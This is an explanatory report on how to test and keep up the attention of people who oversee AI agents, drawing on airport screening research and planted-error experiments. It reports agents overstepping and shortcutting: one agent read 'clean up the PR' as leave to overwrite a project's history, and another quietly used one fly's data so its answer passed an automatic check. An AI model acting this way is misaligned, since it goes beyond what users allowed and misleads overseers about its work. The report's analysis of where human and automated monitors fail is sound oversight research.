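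A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added an image of one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the projected image. If it hadn't, the bag may contain a real threat, so someone searches it. A screener who misses a projected weapon sees a message saying so. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results.

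Projected weapons therefore give screeners a prompt, visible sign of a mistake, which overseers of AI usually lack. They also make weapons seem less rare.

### The rare-target effect

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

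This differs from the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people in vigilance experiments watch for brief signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until they move on. People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people searching for rare targets looked at fewer objects, decided sooner that nothing was there, and became more reluctant to report a target. A reviewer of finished code also has time to look properly, but may stop too soon if the last 200 changes were fine.

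As an AI system improves, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors. The number they miss can still fall, because the AI makes fewer errors. With Wolfe's figures, a reviewer of 100 outputs would miss 3.5 errors on average if 50 outputs were faulty, and 0.3 if one was.

### How many cases it takes to judge one person

Suppose an overseer catches eight of ten planted errors. The measured catch rate is 80%, but an overseer with a much lower true rate could get the same result by luck. The table shows the range of true rates that fit such a result, using a standard method called the Wilson interval.

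| Planted errors caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

A perfect record on a few test cases is weak evidence that an overseer catches most errors. An overseer who catches only half of all errors will still catch three in a row 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). With five test cases, the chance of a perfect record falls to about 3%. For an overseer who catches 90% of errors, it would take 29 test cases to bring that chance below 5%.

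Airports have enough data to show how this works in practice. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how reliably the scores distinguished good screeners from poor ones. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest coming from chance. They split each screener's images into two halves, correlated the two hit rates across screeners, and found that reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

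new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new test is. If a test of 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, it would need about 171 images to reach 0.8 and about 386 to reach 0.9.

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 good enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. In the first six months, screeners needed 93 images to reach 0.7, 159 to reach 0.8 and 357 to reach 0.9. In the last six months they needed 189, 324 and 728, and no screener had seen 728. The average hit rate had risen above 90%, so screeners differed less and chance accounted for more of the variation in their scores. The researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had only learned to recognize the images.

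Using harder test cases can reduce the number needed to tell people's performance apart. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared each screener's hit rates on odd and even days. The two rates correlated at only 0.33 even after seven months among 333 cabin baggage screeners, who found nearly all the projected weapons. The correlation was 0.70 after one month among 74 hold baggage screeners, who had a more difficult set of images.

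A high hit rate can also come from flagging too many items. In the cabin-baggage study, the share of ordinary bags that screeners flagged ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of those bags did contain prohibited items, so the figure isn't an exact false-alarm rate. Hold-baggage systems can measure that rate by also planting images of harmless bags. An employer testing people who oversee AI could likewise plant work that looks odd but is correct, and count how often they reject it.

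Screeners who scored higher on projected images also tended to find more real weapons. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding an item. But screeners found projected weapons more often than real ones, so a screener who scores 90% would probably find fewer than 90% of real threats.

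AI overseers would often take a long time to see enough planted cases. The airport's screeners saw an average of 345 in six months. If 3% of the items in a queue are planted, a person who approves 200 commands a day will see 100 planted commands in about 17 working days. A reviewer who reads 20 code changes a day will need more than seven months to see that many, and may be checking quite differently by then.

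### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, each tester got one planted case, a permission prompt that showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

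Just 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated check caught, but only 5% of those it let through. Most of the commands they caught were therefore ones the software would have stopped anyway.

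Because there were so many testers, the average is precise, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. But each tester had only one case, so the experiment shows almost nothing about any individual. Someone who usually misses such commands could have blocked this one, and approving it could have been a single lapse.

Each tester saw only one planted command, which also makes it harder to interpret the decline mentioned earlier, from about 17% of dangerous commands blocked early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have got there because they approved everything quickly, so they might have missed the command in the first ten minutes too. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late, or whether it chose the moment at random. Planting one command early and another late in the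 same sessions would show whether the same people become less likely to block commands over time, provided that the first command didn't put them on their guard.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have taken less care than a developer with a live database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Some testers may have read the command and not recognised the danger, which would be a lack of skill rather than a lapse in monitoring.

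Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It designed the comparison and published it when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers were still probably not checking well, since 86% approved a command chosen for being obviously dangerous, though the exact figures may not apply to developers at work.

### Fake cheating alerts

Duolingo, a language-learning company, has tested reviewers without their knowledge during their real work. People take its English exam at home on their own computers and use the results in university and visa applications. Software flags possible cheating, and a human proctor watches the recording and decides whether to uphold the alert. One detector looks for typing rhythms that suggest a person is copying a text rather than composing an answer.

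Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake copying alerts to 170 past sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found any cheating. They mixed these sessions into the proctors' ordinary work. The test takers already had their certified results, so a wrong decision could not hurt them. The proctors rejected only 50% of the fake alerts.

*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026) reports that the same proctors consistently scored above 90% on Duolingo's routine measures of accuracy. Both figures can be true if ordinary alerts are nearly always right. If 95 of every 100 alerts are correct, a proctor who upholds all of them without watching the video will be right 95% of the time. Routine accuracy then mostly measures the software, and planting false alerts is one of the few ways to measure what the proctor adds.

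Some of the proctors' errors were not lapses. Their guidelines listed "irregular typing patterns" among the behaviours that could support an alert, but irregular typing was what the software had already reported. A proctor could therefore follow the instructions and uphold an alert with no evidence beyond the alert itself.

Duolingo then rewrote the guidelines. It removed irregular typing from the list, added the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second test a few months later, with 170 different sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

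They also became somewhat more willing to reject genuine alerts, meaning those that the software had really produced:

| | Original guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake alerts upheld (false alarms) | 50% | 29% |
| Genuine alerts upheld (hits) | 91% | 87% |
| Perceptual sensitivity (d′) | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last row treats every genuine alert as correct, which is only roughly true, because nobody knows which of those test takers had cheated. On that assumption, proctors got better at telling genuine alerts from fake ones, rather than just becoming more reluctant to uphold any alert.

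The new guidelines may not explain all of the improvement. Duolingo did not randomly assign proctors to the old and new guidelines, and Belzak and colleagues acknowledge that other changes between the two tests could have contributed.

The fake alerts also revealed differences by nationality that an overall accuracy score would have hidden. In the first test, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts about American, Canadian and French test takers, 40% of those about Indians, and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. In the second test, the figures were 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group had between 15 and 30 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between Western and Chinese test takers in the first test was too large to be plausibly due to chance.

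### Why a missed test is not proof of a lapse

People miss planted errors while they are paying attention, too. If b is the share of the shift that lapses fill, the overall miss rate on randomly timed tests is

miss rate = b × (miss rate during lapses) + (1 − b) × (miss rate when attentive)

Suppose lapses take up 5% of an overseer's shift, and the overseer misses every planted error during a lapse and 10% of them otherwise. The overall miss rate is 5% + 9.5% = 14.5%, so only about a third of the missed errors fall within lapses. The overseer misses the rest because they are difficult to spot or because the overseer lacks the necessary knowledge.

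The chance that a randomly timed test falls during a lapse equals the share of the shift that lapses fill. If this overseer faced 20 tests, an average of one would fall during a lapse, and there is a 36% chance that none would. Even a large increase in lapses would be hard to detect. If they doubled from 5% to 10% of the shift, the miss rate would rise from 14.5% to 19%, and an employer would need about 1,100 tests before the change and another 1,100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Random tests can measure how well a team checks, but they are a slow way to learn that one person has started to lapse more often.

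Employers could instead plant errors when a lapse is more likely, such as late in a shift or when a sensor raises an alarm. If lapses fill 10% of the shift and the earlier detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a test planted in a flagged minute would land in a lapse nearly half the time, compared with 10% of the time for a test planted at random. The employer would also need some tests in unflagged minutes, because the catch rate in flagged minutes alone would understate the overseer's performance over the whole shift.

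Planted cases could help show whether overseers notice their own lapses if researchers combined them with self-reports. Overseers would mark the parts of a shift they think they checked badly, before anyone tells them what they missed. If they missed 40% of planted errors in the marked parts and 10% in the rest, a colleague could use the reports to decide what to recheck first. If the two rates were the same, the reports would be useless for that purpose. Neither Anthropic nor Duolingo reports asking reviewers to do this.

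### Tests that people recognise

A planted case measures ordinary checking only if the overseer thinks it is ordinary work. Baggage screeners say they sometimes spot a weapon projected into an X-ray image because it looks artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes bombs that seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed belongings.

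These flaws seem to distort the results only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners searched images from a real airport's system. About one image in six had a visible flaw. Screeners found weapons more easily when they were at odd angles, but not when they passed through other objects. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Flaws affected about 45% of images where the software had projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray, but only 7% of images of bags, so the airport could avoid most of them by projecting weapons onto bags instead.

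Errors planted in an AI agent's work may be easier to recognise, because the work has a context that a suitcase lacks. A command to delete a customer database looks out of place when the task is to change the colour of a button. A person could block it for that reason alone, and still approve the same command in a session about databases, where it would be more dangerous.

People can also learn to treat the work as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected images of weapons may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it added no image. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects partly for this reason. An overseer of AI agents could develop the same habit if every dangerous command in the past year had turned out to be a test.

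### Errors unlike the real ones

Even a test that nobody recognises may check for the wrong errors. Employers can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and obvious errors are the easiest to invent.

Real errors can be harder to catch than planted ones. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tried its automated check on 52 risky actions that its agent had actually attempted while working for employees, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer has to remember what the user asked for to catch such an error, and a planted command chosen for being clearly dangerous does not test this.

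The 17% is not directly comparable with the 11% that the check missed in the August experiment. Anthropic had improved the check in the meantime, and the 17% comes from 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. But people may well have the same difficulty with actions that look reasonable but go slightly too far.

Employers could draw their test cases from past incidents, as Anthropic did for those 52, or have people who know the work write subtle errors, like the seeded defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. They would also have to keep replacing the test cases. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its images a year, and its screeners' hit rate still rose towards the maximum.

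### Does testing keep people attentive?

If planted cases counteract the rare-target effect, they could be worth using even if nobody looked at the scores. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for that effect, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised the detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. In that remedy, people searched a long run of images with few targets, interrupted by short bursts in which half the images had targets and people were told whether they were right.

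Scattered test cases can work as well as bursts of them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 test displays with feedback helped the students find more of the other Ts, whether the tests came together in the middle or were scattered throughout. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

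But when students had to look for either a T or an O, the test displays helped mainly with the letter that appeared in them more often. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew students' eyes towards items that resembled the tested letter, but did not make them examine more of each display. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) describe a similar result from Wolfe's team, in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. An employer who plants only destructive commands may therefore get overseers who spot deletions quickly but are no better at spotting a leaked password.

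A further experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that test cases help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone is not enough. This fits the expectancy account of the vigilance decrement, in which people report fewer signals as they learn how rare signals are. The finding also implies that the benefit depends on how many cases an employer plants and for how long.

Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same amount of labour to search images for simulated tumours. Either two people examined each image, or one person did and spent the time saved on planted images that always contained a target. The planted images raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. With them, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling images with targets from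 those without. The participants knew about the planted images and their purpose, so the effect does not seem to depend on secrecy.

Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. A reviewer who passes a test on Monday morning may be no more alert than usual by the afternoon. Testing would have to continue through every shift to keep its effect. A catch rate measured during a two-week audit with feedback could also overstate how well people check once the audit ends.

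It remains unclear how much testing is enough. If an agent makes one serious error in 1,000 actions, planting another 30 makes errors about 30 times as common, but they still appear in only 3% of the work, the same rate as at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. Planted cases made up a sixth of the displays in Becker and colleagues' first experiment and far more in Chen and Howe's. An overseer whose real queue contained that many planted cases would fall behind.

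### Publishing catch rates at AI companies

AI companies increasingly use AI agents in their own research and other AI systems to monitor those agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how little of this work people see. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and its staff read about 50 of them.

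The report proposes that companies plant flaws throughout their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and disclose the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It also proposes that companies plant bad recommendations for decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model, and disclose how often people override them. American regulators already require similar tests of airport screeners and of medical laboratories, which must analyse samples without knowing the correct results.

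According to Pistillo and colleagues, outside researchers have tested some of the automated monitors with planted cases, but no company has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. Anthropic's August experiment tested hired users of a product rather than the company's own safety reviewers, so it does not count as such a test.

A company could learn little about those reviewers from a single combined figure. Suppose it plants 100 flaws, the automated monitors catch 90, and people catch two of the remaining ten. The company could truthfully report that only 8% got through, but the reviewers' catch rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 51%. To measure the reviewers, the company would have to plant flaws in the work they read. If the whole team read 50 records a week and 3% of them were planted, it would take more than a year to see 100 planted records.

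Companies would also choose which flaws to plant, and easy ones would produce a high catch rate. Reviewers who rejected nearly everything would have a high catch rate too. A published rate would be more informative if companies also reported the number of cases, a description of the flaws, the share of sound work that reviewers rejected, and whether reviewers knew about the test. Pistillo and colleagues want outside assessors to examine what companies report. They add that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

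Planting flaws in real work is risky because reviewers will miss some of them. In the airport tests the weapon existed only on the screen, in Duolingo's the exam results were already final, and in Anthropic's the dangerous command was only text, so a miss was harmless. A company that hides a security hole in code it uses must be certain that it will remove the hole afterwards.

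## Can an oversight design depend on supervisors noticing their own lapses?

Planted cases and sensors can reveal lapses that overseers don't report. Many oversight arrangements include neither and rely on overseers to notice that they have stopped checking.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it told users "you're always in control", partly because they could interrupt the agent at any point. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) object that a pause button helps only people who can tell when to press it. Overseers who haven't noticed that their minds have wandered can't tell when to press it.

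### Awareness in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to making self-awareness a legal requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers "to remain aware" that people may trust the output too much or accept it automatically, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

This duty falls on the provider, although the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes it as a requirement for overseers to stay alert to automation bias. It concerns people's general tendency to rely too much on AI. Overseers can know about that tendency and still not notice it in themselves, much as sleep-deprived people can expect to do badly without knowing how badly they are doing.

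The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only writes ordinary business software would usually fall outside both groups.

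Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Providers also don't control many of the causes of over-reliance, such as an overseer's workload. The employer controls these, but the Act's separate duties for organisations that use AI don't mention automation bias. Some measures, such as a lighter workload, can reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it.

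The duty would also be hard to enforce. One bad approval can't prove that an overseer relied too much on the AI, so an expert would need to examine many decisions, perhaps checking time stamps for signs of inattention. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers should have to check whether their awareness measures work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Planted cases could help with these checks, and with the World Economic Forum article's proposal that overseers demonstrate that they can override the system.

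### The self-control condition

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer must have the power to change what the system does or what results from it, know enough about the situation, and intend to do the job properly. The fourth is self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it.

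In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe self-control as being in charge of one's own actions, and so not fatigued or drunk. Sterz and colleagues add the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering. They consider such oversight ineffective, however good the person's intentions.

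The self-control condition doesn't explicitly require overseers to notice their lapses, but meeting it often depends on their doing so. An overseer lost in thought may be able to return their attention to the screen, but can't decide to do so until they realise it has drifted. An overseer who knowingly lets their mind wander still has self-control, but fails the condition about intentions.

This distinction affects who deserves blame. In Sterz and colleagues' account, people are morally responsible only if they have power, knowledge and self-control. An overseer who couldn't keep their attention from drifting would therefore not be responsible for an error they missed as a result. Passi and Singh warn that overseers may be blamed anyway and become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who are held responsible for failures that others helped cause.

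Sterz and colleagues suggest that training could help overseers notice their lapses sooner, and Mitchell and colleagues include self-monitoring training in their list of remedies, but neither group tested it. Drescher and colleagues' results give little reason for optimism, since people who were better judges of their own decisions were no better at noticing that their minds had wandered. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, accept that meditation and military training can improve attention, but point out that even experts have lapses.

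### For and against relying on self-reports

Self-reports require almost no resources and can arrive while there is still time to act. They can also reveal things that sensors don't detect. A reviewer who says "I only ran the tests" tells a colleague what still needs checking, while a camera would only show someone looking at code. Overseers who feel tired can ask for relief before they miss anything, without being filmed.

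Some evidence suggests that supervisors' reports on their own monitoring can be useful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people tended to rate themselves as more thorough on the task where they caught the defect, although catching it may have raised the rating. People who have been up all night also usually know that they are impaired.

The main objection is that self-reports may fail when lapses are most common. In Ward and Wegner's study, readers' minds went blank more often as they went on, but they reported it less often. After two weeks of short nights, people felt only slightly sleepy even though their attention kept getting worse. Someone who checks code shallowly may also sincerely believe they checked it well.

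Overseers may also hide the lapses they do notice if they could be fired for admitting them. American aviation regulators try to avoid this problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA. An employer could promise not to punish overseers for reporting lapses, but overseers still could not report lapses they had not noticed.

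Suppose an overseer lapses in 20 of 200 short periods and notices 12 of those lapses, but also wrongly suspects a lapse in 9 of the 180 attentive periods. A colleague who rechecks the 21 reported periods will cover 60% of the lapses by repeating about a tenth of the work, which is an efficient use of the colleague's time.

The other 179 periods are recorded as properly checked, but they still contain eight lapses. A reported lapse is therefore a good reason to recheck a period, but rechecking only the reported periods would miss those eight. The assumed 60% may also be too high, because nobody has measured how often AI overseers notice their lapses.

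### Adding a sensor

An employer might hope that a sensor would catch the lapses that overseers miss. Suppose overseers miss 40% of their lapses and a sensor misses 20%. The share that both miss is

both miss = P(overseer misses) × P(sensor misses, given that the overseer missed)

If overseers miss 40% of their own lapses and a sensor misses 20%, then 8% of lapses (0.4 × 0.2) go undetected by both when the failures are independent. If overseers also miss every lapse that the sensor misses, 20% go undetected.

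| Out of 100 lapses | Independent failures | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect the lapse | 48 | 60 |
| Only the overseer detects it | 12 | 0 |
| Only the sensor detects it | 32 | 20 |
| Neither detects it | 8 | 20 |

With complete overlap, self-reports add nothing to the sensor, because every lapse that the overseer notices is one the sensor would have caught anyway.

Some overlap is likely because the same lapses are hard for both to detect. An overseer who picks up a phone usually knows it, and a camera can see it. Someone who daydreams with their eyes on the screen may not notice, and gives a sensor much weaker signs to work with. The table below keeps the same overall miss rates but divides the lapses into these two kinds:

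| Kind of lapse | Number | Overseer misses | Sensor misses | Expected number that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Mind wandering with eyes on screen | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 20 | 11.2 |

The last column assumes that failures are independent within each kind of lapse. Even so, both miss about 11% of lapses overall instead of 8%, and nearly all of these are mind wandering.

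Training a sensor only on lapses that supervisors caught themselves can make it more likely to detect the same lapses they already notice. An employer who wants to know how much a sensor adds should therefore test it on lapses that supervisors missed, which thought probes can help find.

The example also leaves out false alarms, which would be frequent with current detectors of mind wandering. A sensor with these miss rates would still not help when an overseer pays attention but checks the wrong thing.

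### Time limits and rotation

Some safeguards don't require anyone to detect a lapse. For example, employers can limit how long people monitor without asking how alert they feel. European Union rules do this for airport security screeners, who normally must spend at least 10 minutes away from X-ray images after 20 minutes of continuous screening. Early experimental evidence supports such limits. In Mackworth's clock task, a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in detection.

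The right time limit depends on the job. Sharpe and Tyndall cite research in which lifeguards became significantly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes. They also cite research suggesting that people can directly control an industrial process for up to 45 minutes before their vigilance drops enough that they need more technological support. The limit for approving an AI agent's commands may differ from both.

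Time limits can only prevent lapses that become more common as a shift goes on. In Casner and Schooler's study, pilots' minds wandered as much at the start of a 16-minute flight segment as later, so replacing the pilots every ten minutes might not have helped.

Each new overseer must also spend time finding out what the agent has been doing. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Employers could reduce this catching up by changing overseers between tasks instead of in the middle of one.

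### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Overseers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This avoids anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who becomes more likely to conclude that a defendant will reoffend after seeing a high computer-generated risk score. They report that making people think about a case for a while before deciding partly counters the effect but also makes them less accepting of the system.

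If overseers see the AI's answer first, agreeing is the easiest thing for a distracted person to do. This design makes them answer a yes-or-no question before seeing the AI's answer, so a distracted guess will contradict the AI about half the time. The software can flag the disagreement even if the overseer never notices the lapse.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the overseer is wrong in 10%, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong in only 0.2% of cases, but they will disagree in 11.6%, and someone has to look at those again. Reviewing disagreements therefore takes a lot of work when the AI is much more accurate than the overseer, because most of them will be the overseer's mistakes. It also misses more of the AI's errors if the same cases are hard for both.

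Code reviewers can write down what they will test before they see an agent's code. Writing the whole program first would defeat the purpose of using an agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a reviewer who had planned to test a refund would have exposed the refund defect. Mitchell and colleagues add that writing down a judgement in advance leaves a record for auditors, who could see if a reviewer had written nothing useful.

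### Fewer and weightier approvals

Claude Code users rejected the agent's plans far more often than its permission prompts, which may mean people engage more with larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting agents take routine actions freely, requiring explicit checks before consequential ones, and presenting related actions together for review.

Concentrating on risky actions also makes errors more common among the actions people see. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 prompts, of which ten are dangerous. If software selects the 500 riskiest and these include nine of the dangerous ones, the share of dangerous prompts rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, but no human checks the tenth. If people would have caught 14% of the dangerous prompts among all 10,000, they need to catch about 16% of those among the 500 to catch the same number, while reading a twentieth as many prompts.

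People who try to check everything may not do it well. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

But a supervisor who approves more work at once must see more than the final result. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined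 how the agent had reached its answer.

In another task, a researcher used a simple graph to check the agent's analysis. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the two lines on the graph don't alternate, something has gone wrong. A reviewer can check such a graph far more quickly than a long log, but can still miss some errors. For example, if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, the lines would look normal.

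### Automated blocking

Software that blocks dangerous actions doesn't depend on the overseer being awake or noticing a lapse. In Anthropic's August experiment, the automated check blocked more than six times as many planted commands as the human testers did.

The same experiment shows how much two layers can overlap in what they miss. The software missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers missed 110 of those. If the testers' misses had been independent of the software's, both would have missed about 100. Adding the testers raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

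The overlap may have little to do with lapses. Perhaps some commands didn't look dangerous to either the software or the testers. But the result suggests that an employer can't count on a human approver to catch what an automated check lets through.

Automated blocking also works only for dangers that software can recognise. Anthropic's check sometimes misclassified risky actions as ones the user had agreed to, and no such check is guaranteed to detect that a customer wanted refunds subtracted from a balance. Automated blocking can take over much of the repetitive approval work, but people still have to judge whether the agent is doing the right thing. They may check less carefully if they believe the software will stop anything dangerous.

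### Reviewing suspect work again

An employer can have someone recheck approved work if a lapse comes to light later, for example through a self-report, a sensor alarm or an implausibly quick approval. Someone who approves a 1,000-line code change four seconds after opening it can't have read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who take less and less time while approving just as much, or who don't slow down for more complex work.

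The amount of rechecking depends on the detector. With the better detector from the earlier example and lapses in 10% of one-minute windows, reviewers would recheck 17% of the work and cover 80% of the lapses. With the weaker one, they would recheck about 45% and cover 72%, which may be too much rechecking for anything but important work.

A second reviewer can have the same weaknesses as the first. Both may trust tests that miss a defect, and each may check less carefully because they expect the other to find any problem. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues, having people search in pairs was one of the remedies that failed to improve detection of rare targets. The second reviewer should therefore work separately, and preferably use a different method.

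Article 14 already requires something like this for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities. Because both people check every match, the rule doesn't depend on anyone reporting a lapse.

Gaube and colleagues describe a broader division of the work. One overseer corrects individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance staff check that the system meets legal and contractual requirements. Later reviewers can notice problems that the first overseer missed without realizing it.

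Later review can't undo an irreversible action, such as a payment that has left the bank, so those actions need a check beforehand. But it can still prevent mistakes from spreading, for example through training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a company trains its AI on overseers' approvals, careless approvals can teach the AI to produce work that is easy to approve.

### Paying people to stay vigilant

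Employers could try to prevent lapses by paying people for accurate work. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that as an AI becomes more reliable, it takes a larger reward to make a reviewer's effort worthwhile, because that effort makes less difference to the result. According to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company might rationally respond by delaying the AI, using it with no human check, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people more engaged.

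Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that the problem affects any payment based only on accuracy. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e corrects its mistakes with probability q(e). The submitted answer is then right with probability

1 − p + p × q(e)

Effort affects only the last part, which shrinks as p falls.

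Suppose a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a share e of the AI's errors, and that effort costs them the equivalent of e²/2 pounds per task. If the AI gets a share p of tasks wrong and the employer pays R pounds for each correct answer, the reviewer gains most when e = R × p. An employer who wants half the errors caught must therefore set R at 0.5/p, which rises in inverse proportion to p as errors become rarer.

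| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Average pay per task | Value of the reviewer's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5 | £4.75 | £0.125 |
| 1% | £50 | £49.75 | £0.125 |
| 0.1% | £500 | £499.75 | £0.125 |

At the lowest error rate, the employer pays about £500 for 12.5 pence worth of effort, mostly rewarding the reviewer for answers that the AI got right on its own. Yin and colleagues show that even with more complicated payment rules, if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

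One proposed solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. In this example, a £10 bonus is enough if 5% of tasks contain a planted error. The reviewer catches half of them, so the bonuses average 25 pence per task however reliable the AI becomes. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real work.

The impossibility result depends on the assumption that payments can't be negative. If the employer could fine reviewers for errors, a £500 fine would create the same incentive at the lowest error rate and would also average about 25 pence per task. But an honest reviewer who missed one difficult error would owe £500, which few people would accept and many employment laws would forbid.

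The model also treats effort as a choice. That fits deliberate skipping and perhaps some shallow checking, but people don't choose to have a microsleep or to zone out without noticing. Payment and immediate feedback together led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers, but they still accepted most of them. Bonuses may therefore do more to make attentive people check carefully than to reduce the lapses people don't notice.

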